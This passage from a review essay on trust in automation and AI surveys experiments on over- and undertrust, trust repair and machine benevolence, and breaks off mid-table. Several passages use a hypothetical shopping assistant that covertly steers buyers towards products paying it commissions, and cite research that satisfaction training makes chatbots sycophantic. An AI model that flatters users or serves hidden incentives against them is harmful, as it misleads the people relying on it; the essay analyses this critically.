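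However, the decline may not be a stable finding. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) reports a similar experiment by some of the same researchers, with 80 participants. This time, participants gave an answer before seeing the aid's advice. Trust did not change significantly in either the group whose aid improved or the group whose aid got worse. But when participants disagreed with the aid, they tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse.

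Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change independently of trust. This can happen even if participants don't notice how reliable the aid is. When the aid is always right, participants are wrong whenever they disagree with it, and they are often unsure of those answers. An aid that is right half the time also contradicts many answers that participants have good reason to keep. People who give way when they feel unsure would therefore follow a good aid more often than a bad one, even if they trusted both equally. The researchers also suspect that participants lacked the feedback to judge how well they were doing, which would explain why the ratings barely moved.

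Experience can mislead people even when a machine works perfectly. In Beggiato and colleagues' on-road study of adaptive cruise control, drivers' trust rose and never dropped substantially, even as they forgot the system limits they had not encountered. Every model in this section would predict the rise in trust, because drivers saw successes and no failures. None of them accounts for a person knowing about a possible failure in advance and then forgetting it.

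Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should measure experience by the number of distinct situations a driver has met, rather than by distance or time. A thousand kilometres of wide motorway curves are good evidence of how a system handles such curves. Treating them as evidence about driving in general would produce confident trust with little functional specificity.

### Learning about AI advisers

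A conversational AI may correct a sentence and plan a trip within a few minutes, with very different accuracy at each. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated assistant on three tasks of ten trials each. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. In each trial, participants either answered themselves or delegated to the assistant. They then saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, even if they had not delegated, and estimated its chance of being right next time. Participants who distrusted the assistant could therefore still see how accurate it was, unlike people who stop using a pump controller they distrust.

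The researchers compared these estimates with the beta-binomial model. To work out how firmly each person held their initial belief, they asked what the person would think if the assistant's next answer were right, and what they would think if it were wrong. The model then gives the change that each outcome should produce:

change = (outcome − current estimate) ÷ (imagined outcomes + outcomes seen so far)

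The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For example, someone who expects 50% accuracy, as firmly as if they had already seen four outcomes, should move to 60% after one right answer, because the gap of 0.5 between the outcome and their expectation is divided by 5 (the four imagined outcomes plus the new one). Participants typically moved in the right direction but about half as far, which in this case would take them to 55%.

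Biswas and colleagues interpret this as conservatism, a well-known tendency to revise beliefs too little. People may instead have exaggerated when they predicted their own reactions. The benchmark depends on those predictions, so exaggeration would make normal learning look slow.

Beliefs also carried over between tasks. A participant whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. The researchers consider it rational to reset completely because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, because all the answers appeared to come from one assistant, and a system that does badly at one task may well be worse at others. Still, the assistant's accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%, so even a small carryover could lead people to delegate the wrong tasks.

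Experience can also teach people how to interpret an AI's signals. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people predict whether an AI would be right from the confidence it displayed. In some conditions the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and in one its confidence was reversed, so that it was high when the AI was wrong. Participants learned robustly from repeated experience. This skill differs from settling on an overall level of trust and is more useful for resolution, because someone who can interpret a distorted signal can still tell good answers from bad.

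### Recovery after a failure

A machine can regain trust most directly by working properly again, as long as people are still using it. In a driving simulator, 31 people rode in an automated car on a motorway, and for about half of them the car malfunctioned partway through, slowing down and stopping safely at the roadside. On a seven-point scale, that group's trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then returned to 5.74 after the next successful overtaking manoeuvre. By the end of the automated drive, they trusted the car about as much as the people who had seen no malfunction. A failure that caused a crash would presumably have reduced trust for longer.

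A second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether an explanation in advance would help maintain trust. Some participants learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could disrupt the car's sensors, and practised a safe stop. After the malfunction their trust barely changed, from 5.75 to 5.67, while trust among people without this preparation fell from 5.60 to 5.13. The warning did not noticeably lower trust at the start either. Each of these groups had only 11 or 12 people, so a small drop could have gone undetected. Participants in the first experiment had also experienced a malfunction during practice, but without learning its cause, and their trust still fell when it happened again. This suggests that the explanation helped more than the practice did.

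Explanations can also restore too much trust. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found that people who saw an automated aid make errors came to distrust it, even when it was reliable, unless they knew why it might err. Knowing the reason increased trust and reliance even when this was unwarranted. An explanation helps calibration when people learn from it which cases to watch for, but it can harm calibration if it only excuses the errors.

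Correcting a mistake does not necessarily repair trust in whoever made it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, gave 157 people a simulated meeting with a human academic adviser, who helped them choose courses. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid choice. Either the adviser or an AI assistant then caught the error, so every participant ended up with a valid schedule. Participants still trusted the adviser less after an error and were less willing to consult the adviser again, and they did not trust the AI more for catching it.

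The loss of trust in the adviser makes sense, because a corrected error is still evidence about the person who made it. It is less obvious why participants gave the AI no credit, but they met it only once and dealt mainly with the adviser, so they may have had little reason to form a separate opinion of it. Kim and colleagues measured trust after a single interaction. They cite Han and Ko (2025), who found that trust in an AI adviser fell sharply after conspicuous errors and partly recovered after later corrections.

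### Failures of competence and failures of good faith

How well an apology repairs trust depends on what the person is apologising for. In experiments by Peter Kim and colleagues (2004), participants judged a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in an earlier job. An apology repaired trust better than a denial when the applicant was accused of not knowing the tax rules, but a denial worked better when the accusation was deliberate wrongdoing.

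One explanation is that people draw different conclusions from mistakes than from cheating. Even competent people sometimes make mistakes, so admitting one and promising to learn from it does little damage to trust. But because honest people rarely cheat, others take an admission of cheating as evidence of dishonesty, and a promise can't easily undo that impression.

Bayes' rule shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a user is 90% sure that an assistant is competent. A competent assistant errs 5% of the time and an incompetent one 30%. One error lowers the user's confidence to 60%, and about six correct answers restore it. Suppose the user is also 90% sure that the assistant is loyal. A loyal assistant acts against the user's interests once in a thousand decisions, perhaps through a misunderstanding, and a disloyal one does so once in ten. One such act lowers the user's confidence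 in the assistant's loyalty to about 8%, and restoring it takes about 44 blameless decisions. These rates are invented, but the reason for the slow recovery applies generally. A disloyal assistant also behaves well most of the time, so good behaviour is weak evidence of loyalty.

It is less certain whether people respond to machines in this way. The lending experiment by Gibson and colleagues ended with the robot's broken promises, so it could show how trust fell but not how it recovered. Most experiments on recovery, including those with the automated car, used machines that malfunctioned and plainly weren't serving anyone else's interests. They found that trust returns after a few successes, which is good evidence about trust in a machine's competence but may not apply to trust in its benevolence. A buyer who discovers that a shopping assistant has been steering them towards products that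 pay it high commissions has little reason to be reassured by its next few good recommendations, because they would look much the same if the commissions were still in place.

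## Evidence that people trust machines too much or too little

People may be wrong either to keep trusting a machine after it fails or to give up on it. To tell which, researchers need to know how well the machine performs, so most experimenters make it fail on purpose. Few measure trust as an attitude, and more often they infer it from what people do, although trust isn't the only reason people rely on a machine.

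Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestions over other evidence. It can lead people to act on a wrong suggestion (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission).

### Failures that operators miss

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the researchers recorded how many of these the participants caught. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

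After about 20 minutes, participants using the routine with constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than those using the one with variable reliability. When people only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was, so competing tasks were an important part of the cause.

The experiment measured detection, which is evidence about reliance and only indirectly about trust. Overtrust explains the result for people whose routine was consistently good. But the constant condition also included people whose routine was consistently poor, and it is hard to see why they would have trusted it highly. They may have settled into dividing their attention in a fixed way, while the changes in the variable condition may have given people a reason to keep checking the routine.

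Experienced operators also miss failures. Parasuraman and Manzey's review describes a 1998 experiment in which pilots with about 440 flight hours caught more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed complacency. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air traffic controllers used a device that warned them of conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When it failed near the end of the session, considerably fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they worked entirely by hand.

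Asking people about their reliance on automation is not enough, because they may describe themselves as more cautious than they are. In another experiment, pilots in a simulator received a false automated alert telling them to shut down an engine, and all of them did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would never shut down an engine in response to such an alert and would reduce it to idle instead.

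### Following a robot through smoke

*In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) describes how Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a building fire to test whether people would follow a robot that had already made mistakes. The researchers asked 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to follow a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. In some cases it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. In others it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

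Once the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. They opened the door and saw the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in through.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. Another 16 volunteers took part in smaller studies of different failures. Of the 42 volunteers in total, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three left through the marked exit, according to Bioscience Technology's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016). Some people followed it even when it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture.

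These figures measure reliance, and people may have followed the robot without thinking it competent. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. The volunteers may have known they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or assumed that the experiment required it. The main experiment was also small. Even if one person in five would normally refuse to follow a robot that had navigated badly, there would be about a 1 in 18 chance that all 13 people in that condition would follow it.

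Three of the same researchers got a very different result in a virtual maze. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, recruited 106 people online for one experiment and 129 for another. Participants had to escape a simulated office building, with either a bonus for speed or a time limit for survival. Before each of two rounds, they chose whether to use a robot guide. The robot either led them straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, took a roundabout route of about 90 seconds, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

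In one study, reported trust in a robot fell by 53% when it performed poorly. Trust and reliance were closely related, with a correlation of 0.745 between reporting trust in the robot and choosing it.

According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute's account, the robot in the fire may have become an "authority figure" under the pressure of an emergency. The experiments also differed in how much harm the robot's earlier failure had done. In the maze, bad guidance lost people time they needed, and they then had to decide whether to use the robot for the same task again. In the building, the robot had only led people on a detour on the way to a survey, which did little harm. The researchers managed to stop people following the robot only by having it make errors during the emergency itself. People may therefore discount a failure that seems to have little to do with their present problem,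 which would be a weakness in functional specificity as much as an excess of trust.

### Accepting wrong advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how much people relied on a robot that gave random advice. In their first experiment, 135 people took part in a simulation of drone warfare. On each of 12 trials, they saw eight images in quick succession, four marked as containing enemies and four as containing civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to identify it from memory as enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and the participant could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

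Participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed. Their initial answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% when it disagreed. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference to these reversals.

Participants still showed some judgement about which answers to reverse. If they had reversed 58.3% of their answers at random, their accuracy would have fallen to about 46%. They were initially more confident in the answers they kept (66 out of 100) than in those they reversed (49).

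The experiment measured reliance directly and asked about the robot's qualities afterwards. People who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often, which suggests that they were responding to its apparent competence as well as to social pressure. The robot answered at random, so their trust was too high. But their trust may not have been unreasonable, because the robot claimed it could process images and participants never learned which answers were right. They had very little evidence of whether the robot was more accurate than they were.

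Doctors also accept wrong advice, from people as well as machines. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians advice on diagnosing chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all of it, but it was labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label. Wrong advice still reduced physicians' accuracy under either label, so the radiologists' scepticism did not protect them. Much of what looks like automation bias may be a general tendency to follow advice.

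### Drivers who stop watching the road

Driver assistance provides the clearest evidence of harm outside the laboratory. Walker and colleagues cite reports by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the Dutch Safety Board that link crashes, some fatal, to overtrust in the technology. In 2024 NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to supervise. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a role, and described a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

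Crash investigations show that misuse can kill people but not how common it is. The reports omit drivers who misuse a system without crashing and drivers who leave a useful system switched off. Investigators also have to infer a driver's trust from behaviour, such as failing to brake for a visible obstacle.

Slow reactions can have causes other than too much trust. In one simulator experiment, people spent 40 minutes watching for hazards that a partially automated car might not handle. They detected fewer hazards as time went on, especially when the monitoring was more demanding, and reported high workload and stress. A driver can know that the car may fail and still be unable to keep watching for hazards, so telling the driver to trust the car less would help little.

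Trust and inattention can also reinforce each other. Walker and colleagues point out that drivers who read or use a phone while the car drives do not see how the system behaves, so they have less chance to learn its limits.

### Rejecting a machine that has made mistakes

Dzindolet and colleagues found that people who see a reliable aid err may come to distrust it, which is some of the best-known evidence of undertrust. In their three studies, students judged whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, and an automated aid gave its own answer. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy. The researchers measured both trust and reliance, so they could link the later loss of trust to students' reliance on the aid.

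The aid's mistakes may have been especially damaging to trust when the students could see the right answer for themselves. An aid that overlooks a soldier in plain view looks incompetent, even if it finds many soldiers that a person would miss. The students would notice the obvious mistake more readily than the difficult finds.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used the term algorithm aversion for people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In five studies, participants watched a statistical model, a person, both or neither make forecasts. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or on a human's. People who had seen the model perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. They also lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the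 same mistake. The studies therefore measured reliance, through participants' choices, and also confidence, an attitude close to trust.

Later work found limits to this result. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) ran six experiments on "algorithm appreciation", using tasks such as estimating a person's weight from a photograph and forecasting the popularity of songs. Lay participants gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

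The two sets of results are compatible, because Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion mainly after people had watched an algorithm err, while Logg and colleagues generally gave people advice without a record of its mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey also found in a 2018 paper that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, so the aversion is probably not a fixed dislike of machines.

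Warning systems are another source of undertrust. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and argue that designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose one in 1,000 inspections involves a fault, and an alarm detects 99% of faults but also sounds in 5% of fault-free inspections. In 100,000 inspections, it will sound for 99 faults and give 4,995 false alarms, so about 98% of its alarms will be false.

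An operator who expects each alarm to be false is usually right. But ignoring the alarms entirely wastes useful information, because an alarm raises the chance of a fault from 0.1% to about 2%. Whether ignoring them counts as undertrust depends on how bad a missed fault would be and how long it takes to check an alarm.

### Accepting and rejecting AI answers

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) found that the same people sometimes relied on AI too much and sometimes too little. They ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AI agents. On one type of question, a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions. They measured reliance but did not ask how much the players trusted the agents.

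Teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the AI answers and 81.7% afterwards. An AI teammate picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. When teams' first answer was wrong, they failed to adopt a correct AI answer on 3.9% of opportunities. When their first answer was right, they abandoned it for a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time.

Based on these percentages, undertrust seems to have been more than twice as common as overtrust, but the balance between them depended on whether either AI had agreed with the team's first answer.

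| Did an AI agree with the team's first answer? | Missed good advice | Misled by bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 64.5% of 31 cases | 0.5% of 604 cases |
| No | 2.0% of 967 cases | 12.9% of 62 cases |
| All cases | 3.9% of 998 cases | 1.7% of 666 cases |

About half of the missed opportunities came from 31 cases in which one AI repeated the team's mistake and the other had the right answer. "Undertrust in AI" is a slightly odd label for these cases, because the team was also agreeing with an AI. When neither AI supported the team's first answer, teams were more likely to give up a right answer than to keep a wrong one.

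The overall comparison is also less precise than it looks. The two groups in the table should not overlap, because a team's first answer cannot be both right and wrong, but they add up to 1,664 cases, more than the 1,440 decisions reported. The percentages amount to only about 39 missed opportunities and 11 cases of being misled. These results are good evidence that these players used AI advice well, but weak evidence about which error is more common in general.

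Teams that were confident in their first answer missed good advice more often than unsure teams (16.9% versus 1.1% of the time) but were misled less often (1.3% versus 8.8%), although the 8.8% figure comes from only 34 cases. This pattern is consistent with people weighing advice against their own certainty.

The same teams erred in the other direction when they had to decide whether an AI could answer without them. On a different type of question, where players raced to answer first, a team could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering. Muting improved the scores of eight of the nine teams, but 73% of the decisions to mute came too late, 18% too early and 9% at the best possible moment. Gor and colleagues interpret late muting as over-reliance. That is partly unfair, because the best moment is clear only to someone who already knows what the AI will get wrong, and a team usually needs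 to see some mistakes before it has a good reason to mute it.

The players were motivated experts who got better at choosing between conflicting AI answers as the tournament went on. The question writers wrote questions to expose the weaknesses of both people and AI. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which much stronger systems have since replaced. People with less knowledge, or with an AI whose mistakes are rarer and subtler, may not do as well.

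Evidence about everyday use relies more on what people say. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, nearly all chatbot users, about false but plausible answers. Of the users, 49% said such errors had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. The survey measured only reported trust.

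Participants whose trust did not change did not necessarily trust chatbots too much. Most participants (82%) already knew that chatbots make such errors, so they may have learned nothing new from encountering one. About one in nine said they adjusted their trust to the importance of the task. Some who reported a significant loss of trust seem to have lost it during the survey, when they saw an example. If they had never considered that a chatbot could invent an answer, losing some trust may have been an improvement.

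Programmers can misjudge an AI tool even after hours of using it. In a trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden on each. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed they had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when the tools were allowed. The developers used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current coding agents. Their misjudgment is still a useful warning about self-assessment, because direct experience did not correct it. The trial measured how useful they thought the tools were, which is related to trust but not the same.

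### Which error is more common?

Gor and colleagues cite a systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues (2025) that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance when people work with AI. A review of automation bias by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) instead emphasises over-reliance. It estimated that wrong advice from computerised decision support increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. But this estimate compares people who received wrong advice with people who received none, so it cannot show how often people reject good advice.

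The accuracy of the machine can decide the answer before anyone takes part. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and follows an AI in half of all disagreements, chosen at random. If the person's errors are independent of the AI's, 100 decisions would produce these results on average:

| AI accuracy | Good advice missed | Misled by bad advice |
|---|---|---|
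| 95% | 9.5 | 2 |
| 80% | 8 | 8 |
| 60% | 6 | 16 |

The person behaves the same way in each row. With an accurate AI, most errors look like undertrust because the AI is right in most disagreements. With a poor AI, most look like overtrust. Researchers who study automation bias often plant wrong advice, while those who study algorithm aversion usually choose an algorithm that outperforms people. Each method gives people many chances to make the error being studied and few to make the other.

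Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance avoid this problem. In the example, both are 50% in every row, but equal rates do not mean that the person relies on the AI the right amount. If this person can't tell which cases the AI will get wrong, they should always follow the AI that is right 95% of the time and never follow the one that is right 60% of the time.

Some studies cited as evidence of undertrust don't measure it. Gor and colleagues cite Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) for the claim that judges ignored helpful AI recommendations about bail. That study compared judges' past decisions with the predictions of an algorithm the judges had never seen. It is evidence that judges might have benefited from the algorithm, but it didn't test whether they would have followed it.

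In experiments, people tend to rely on a machine too little when they have seen it make an obvious mistake, feel sure of their own answer, or can easily do the task themselves. They tend to rely on it too much when its errors are hard to see, they are busy with other tasks, or the judgement is so difficult that they doubt themselves. The same person can make both errors on the same day. For example, a doctor might reject an AI's correct suggestion about a familiar disease and accept an incorrect one about a rare disease without question.

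However, people who rely on a machine when a task is difficult are not always overtrusting it, because an unsure person has good reason to follow an adviser who knows more. In the trivia tournaments, teams that had no answer or were not confident in theirs accepted the AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of those cases.

### Are the experiments realistic?

Equipment in a cockpit or on a ship's bridge may work for years between serious failures, as the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver did. Experimenters would collect almost no data if failures were that rare, so automation in the laboratory often fails several times an hour. We therefore can't use the percentages from these experiments to estimate how often operators miss a failure at work.

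It isn't clear which way this distorts the results. Operators will miss some things at work because they sensibly check a reliable machine less often. But people are also less likely to notice something they have stopped expecting, so the laboratory figures could be too optimistic. The simulation with air traffic controllers is closer to working conditions because the device failed late in the session. The controllers still missed more with the device than without it.

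A second objection is that people have limited time and attention, so not checking may be reasonable. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. That figure alone doesn't show overtrust, just as not checking a calculator doesn't. It is more concerning that over half of the employees in the same survey reported making mistakes at work because they relied on AI too much. But not checking may still be reasonable, since an occasional mistake may do less harm than losing the time it takes to check everything.

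In *The Development of Overtrust*, participants imagined that they had gone on holiday and left a robot to feed their cat. They could call to check that the cat had eaten, but only by missing a jungle trip. After several successful feedings, the robot failed. The researchers counted people who had skipped the call as showing overtrust.

Whether that label is fair depends on the risk. Suppose the robot has worked ten times and the owner knows nothing else about it. The counting model of trust, starting from one imagined success and one imagined failure, gives it a 1 in 12 chance of failing next time. If the owner would rather miss 12 trips than let the cat go hungry once, making the call is worth it, and skipping it is a mistake even if the robot works. If the robot had worked 10,000 times, almost any owner could reasonably skip the call, and the failure would be bad luck. The participants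 also knew that no cat would starve, which made the imaginary jungle trip more attractive.

The effort saved by not checking a machine may excuse people who miss its failures, but it is a weaker excuse for people who accept its bad advice after reflection. Participants in the drone simulation had already made their own judgement when the robot disagreed, and keeping it would have taken no more work than changing it. Yet they changed it more often than not, even though the robot's answers were random.

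## Benevolence in a machine and the effect of seeming well-meaning

In most experiments on overtrust, the machine fails at its task and participants have no reason to ask whose interests it serves. The robot that guided people through smoke had navigated badly, but nobody suspected it of working for someone else. Trust in benevolence depends on whose interests an agent serves, and for a machine it isn't obvious what a correct answer would be.

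Lee and See describe a basic obstacle to applying research on trust between people to trust in automation. Loyalty, benevolence and shared values are central to trust between people, they write, and all reflect the trusted person's intentions. Automation has no intentions, but in their view it embodies its designers' intentions because it was designed for a purpose.

### Trust in the designers

Set out in steps, the argument is:

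1. To trust a machine's purpose is to believe that it is oriented towards one's interests.
2. Only something with intentions can be oriented towards anyone's interests.
3. Automation has no intentions.
4. Its designers do have intentions, and the machine carries them out.
5. So trust in a machine's purpose can be correct only as trust in its designers' intentions.

Lee and See leave the second step unstated, and they don't claim that people reason this way. They expect people to attribute motives to the machine itself as it becomes more sophisticated, especially if it speaks.

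A thermostat fits the argument well. It turns on the heating when the room is colder than the set temperature, and nobody wonders whether it cares about the people in the room. But even in this case, the fourth step has to include anyone who controls the machine's goal, not only its designers. If a landlord locks the thermostat at 17 degrees to save money, the manufacturer's good intentions don't help the tenants.

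The engineers who built a shopping assistant paid by sellers may have hoped to help buyers, while its owner later decided to rank products by commission. The assistant could also leave out cheaper products without anyone having planned it, if the owner trained it to maximise revenue and leaving them out raised revenue. A buyer therefore needs to know what the owner rewards the assistant for, as well as what its makers meant it to do.

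The argument is weakest for a conversational agent trained to show a caring character. Its developers reward some kinds of answer during training rather than writing the answers themselves, and the agent may learn something other than what they intended. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) argues that training on users' immediate satisfaction can make a model more likely to appease people and less likely to give accurate, constructive advice. Well-meaning developers could thus produce an agent that flatters its users, while a company that cared only about profit could produce one that serves them well. People who trust such an agent's purpose are therefore relying on its developers' skill as well as their intentions.

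The third step is also open to dispute for an agent that pursues a goal through many actions and changes its approach when something gets in the way. Whether such an agent has intentions is unsettled, but calibration may not depend on the answer, because the second step is doubtful too. An agent could be reliably oriented towards a person's interests without having feelings. It would give the answer that served the user even if another would please them more, the user couldn't tell the difference, or the choice cost its owner money. A thermostat can't be benevolent even in this limited sense, because nothing in it represents anyone's interests, and it heats a house whether or not anyone is there.

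Researchers can test this kind of benevolence, at least in part, by creating situations where the user's interests conflict with something else the agent might favour, but not by judging whether the agent sounds caring.

### Trusting and merely relying

Many philosophers would say that people can rely on an agent with no goodwill but cannot trust it. Annette Baier drew this distinction in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). In her example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular walks as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. For Baier, trust is reliance on another's goodwill, so a person who trusts can be betrayed as well as disappointed.

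On this view, benevolence means caring about the other person's good. A household relies on its thermostat without trusting it in this sense. A buyer who believes a shopping assistant is on their side may have grounds to complain of betrayal, but by the assistant's owner. A conversational agent is harder to classify. It might have goodwill if goodwill is a steady disposition to act for someone's good, but if goodwill requires feeling, even a perfectly helpful agent without feelings would deserve only reliance.

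People may trust an agent in Baier's sense whether or not it can return that trust. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of people with intimate attachments to AI systems. Many of them described distress when the system's behaviour changed or when they were reminded that it was artificial. This distress is closer to feeling let down than to finding that a device is inaccurate.

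The political theorist Russell Hardin required much less. He described trust as "encapsulated interest", meaning that one person trusts another when they believe the other has an interest in taking their interests seriously, typically because the other wants the relationship to continue. An incentive would count as benevolence on this account, even without kindness, and for a machine without interests of its own, the incentive must belong to its owner.

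The owner of a shopping assistant wants buyers to return, so it has a reason to avoid recommending products that break. It has no such reason to show them cheaper products they would otherwise never hear about. A company that sells subscriptions to a conversational agent wants satisfied customers, so it has a reason to look after their interests only where doing so affects their satisfaction. Hardin's account therefore makes benevolence easier to investigate, since incentives are often public, but it also shows where those incentives stop protecting the user.

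Baier proposed a further test that both views could accept. Roughly, a trusting relationship is sound if it would survive each side learning what the other relies on. The shopping assistant fails this test because its owner relies on the buyer not knowing about the commissions.

### Polite and rude automation

Users rarely know the incentives of a machine's owner, so they judge whether the machine means well by its manners, tone and stated aims. Parasuraman and Miller (2004), in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, argued that manners matter even with machines that have no face or voice. In their reinterpretation of the grounding of the ship *Royal Majesty*, the officers took the lack of a clear notice as a sign that all was well, because a human colleague who lost the satellite signal would have told them clearly.

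Parasuraman and Miller tested the idea with 16 people, some of them pilots, in a flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated aid helped them diagnose engine faults. The polite version gave five seconds' warning before offering advice, gave no advice if the participant was already doing what it would suggest, and waited for them to finish each step. The rude version interrupted without warning and urged the next step too early. The advice was right for either six or eight out of ten malfunctions.

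Participants diagnosed more faults correctly when the aid was more reliable, and also when it was polite. They did almost as well with the polite but less reliable aid as with the rude but more reliable one. Trust ratings followed the same pattern. Performance and trust were highest when the aid was both reliable and polite.

Participants trusted the polite aid more even though it was unreliable, but they also performed better with it, so some of the extra trust was deserved. Advice is more useful when a person can act on it than when it interrupts another step. The experiment can't separate this practical benefit from an impression of courtesy.

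Parasuraman and Miller checked whether interruption alone explained the result. They interrupted another four participants with general reminders that did not tell them what to do next, and found no significant effect on trust or diagnosis. They took this as a sign that the rudeness came from nagging people about things they were already doing. But with only four participants, they could easily have missed an effect.

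The later paper *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024) used the same two levels of reliability but found that bad etiquette increased people's reliance on the automation. With the most capable automation this improved their performance, but they also reported a higher workload and less confidence in themselves. One possible explanation is that reliance depends on how much people trust the machine compared with how much they trust themselves. A machine that keeps hurrying its users may make them doubt their own ability, and so rely on it more without trusting it more.

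Lee and See had also warned that people may use a machine's manners to decide what kind of partner it is, and then expect it to perform like others of that kind. A navigation aid with the clipped, precise phrasing of an air traffic controller might lead a driver to expect a controller's accuracy.

### A robot that states its intentions

A machine's makers can also tell people that it means well. In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), Joseph Lyons and colleagues showed 320 people a video of a robot guarding an entrance. The robot checked three visitors' credentials, let them in or sent them back to a checkpoint, and used a non-lethal weapon on one of them. The researchers varied whether the robot acted reliably and gave each participant one of four descriptions of its social intent.

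The robot's reliability affected both how trustworthy people thought it was and whether they were willing to be vulnerable to it. Its stated intent affected only how trustworthy they thought it was. In Lee and See's terms, stated intent changed people's attitude to the robot but did not detectably change what they were willing to risk. According to Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, people thought a robot was more benevolent and principled if its stated intent was to sacrifice itself for others.

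Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024), in *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, tested the idea again with 340 people and varied how much the robot could decide for itself. This time, participants trusted the robot more when it was described as benevolent than when it was described as self-protective. Intent seemed to matter most when the robot could choose how to act on it.

Someone who knows that a robot must follow fixed rules can judge it by those rules, as they would a thermostat. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues similarly contrast an autopilot, which does a predictable job that a pilot can easily check, with an autonomous drone that replaces the pilot's wingman. The pilot has to believe that the drone will help in situations nobody specified beforehand.

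But manufacturers can easily make these statements even if they don't mean well. Suppose 95% of well-meaning manufacturers and 90% of the rest would describe their robot as benevolent. Someone who was 70% sure that a manufacturer meant well should then be about 71% sure after reading the description. The experiments may overstate how much such a statement would influence someone at the gate, because the participants had no other evidence of the robot's intentions and only watched it deal with other people.

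### Warmth, competence and human-likeness

Conversational AI can convey warmth in every sentence. Kadambi and colleagues tested how much this affects trust by instructing a chatbot to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of warmth and of competence, varying the two independently. Each of the 58 people in this part of the study talked to all nine resulting versions about biology, history, healthy living or relationships, and rated each version on seven-point scales.

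| Change in the chatbot | Effect on trust | Effect on human-likeness |
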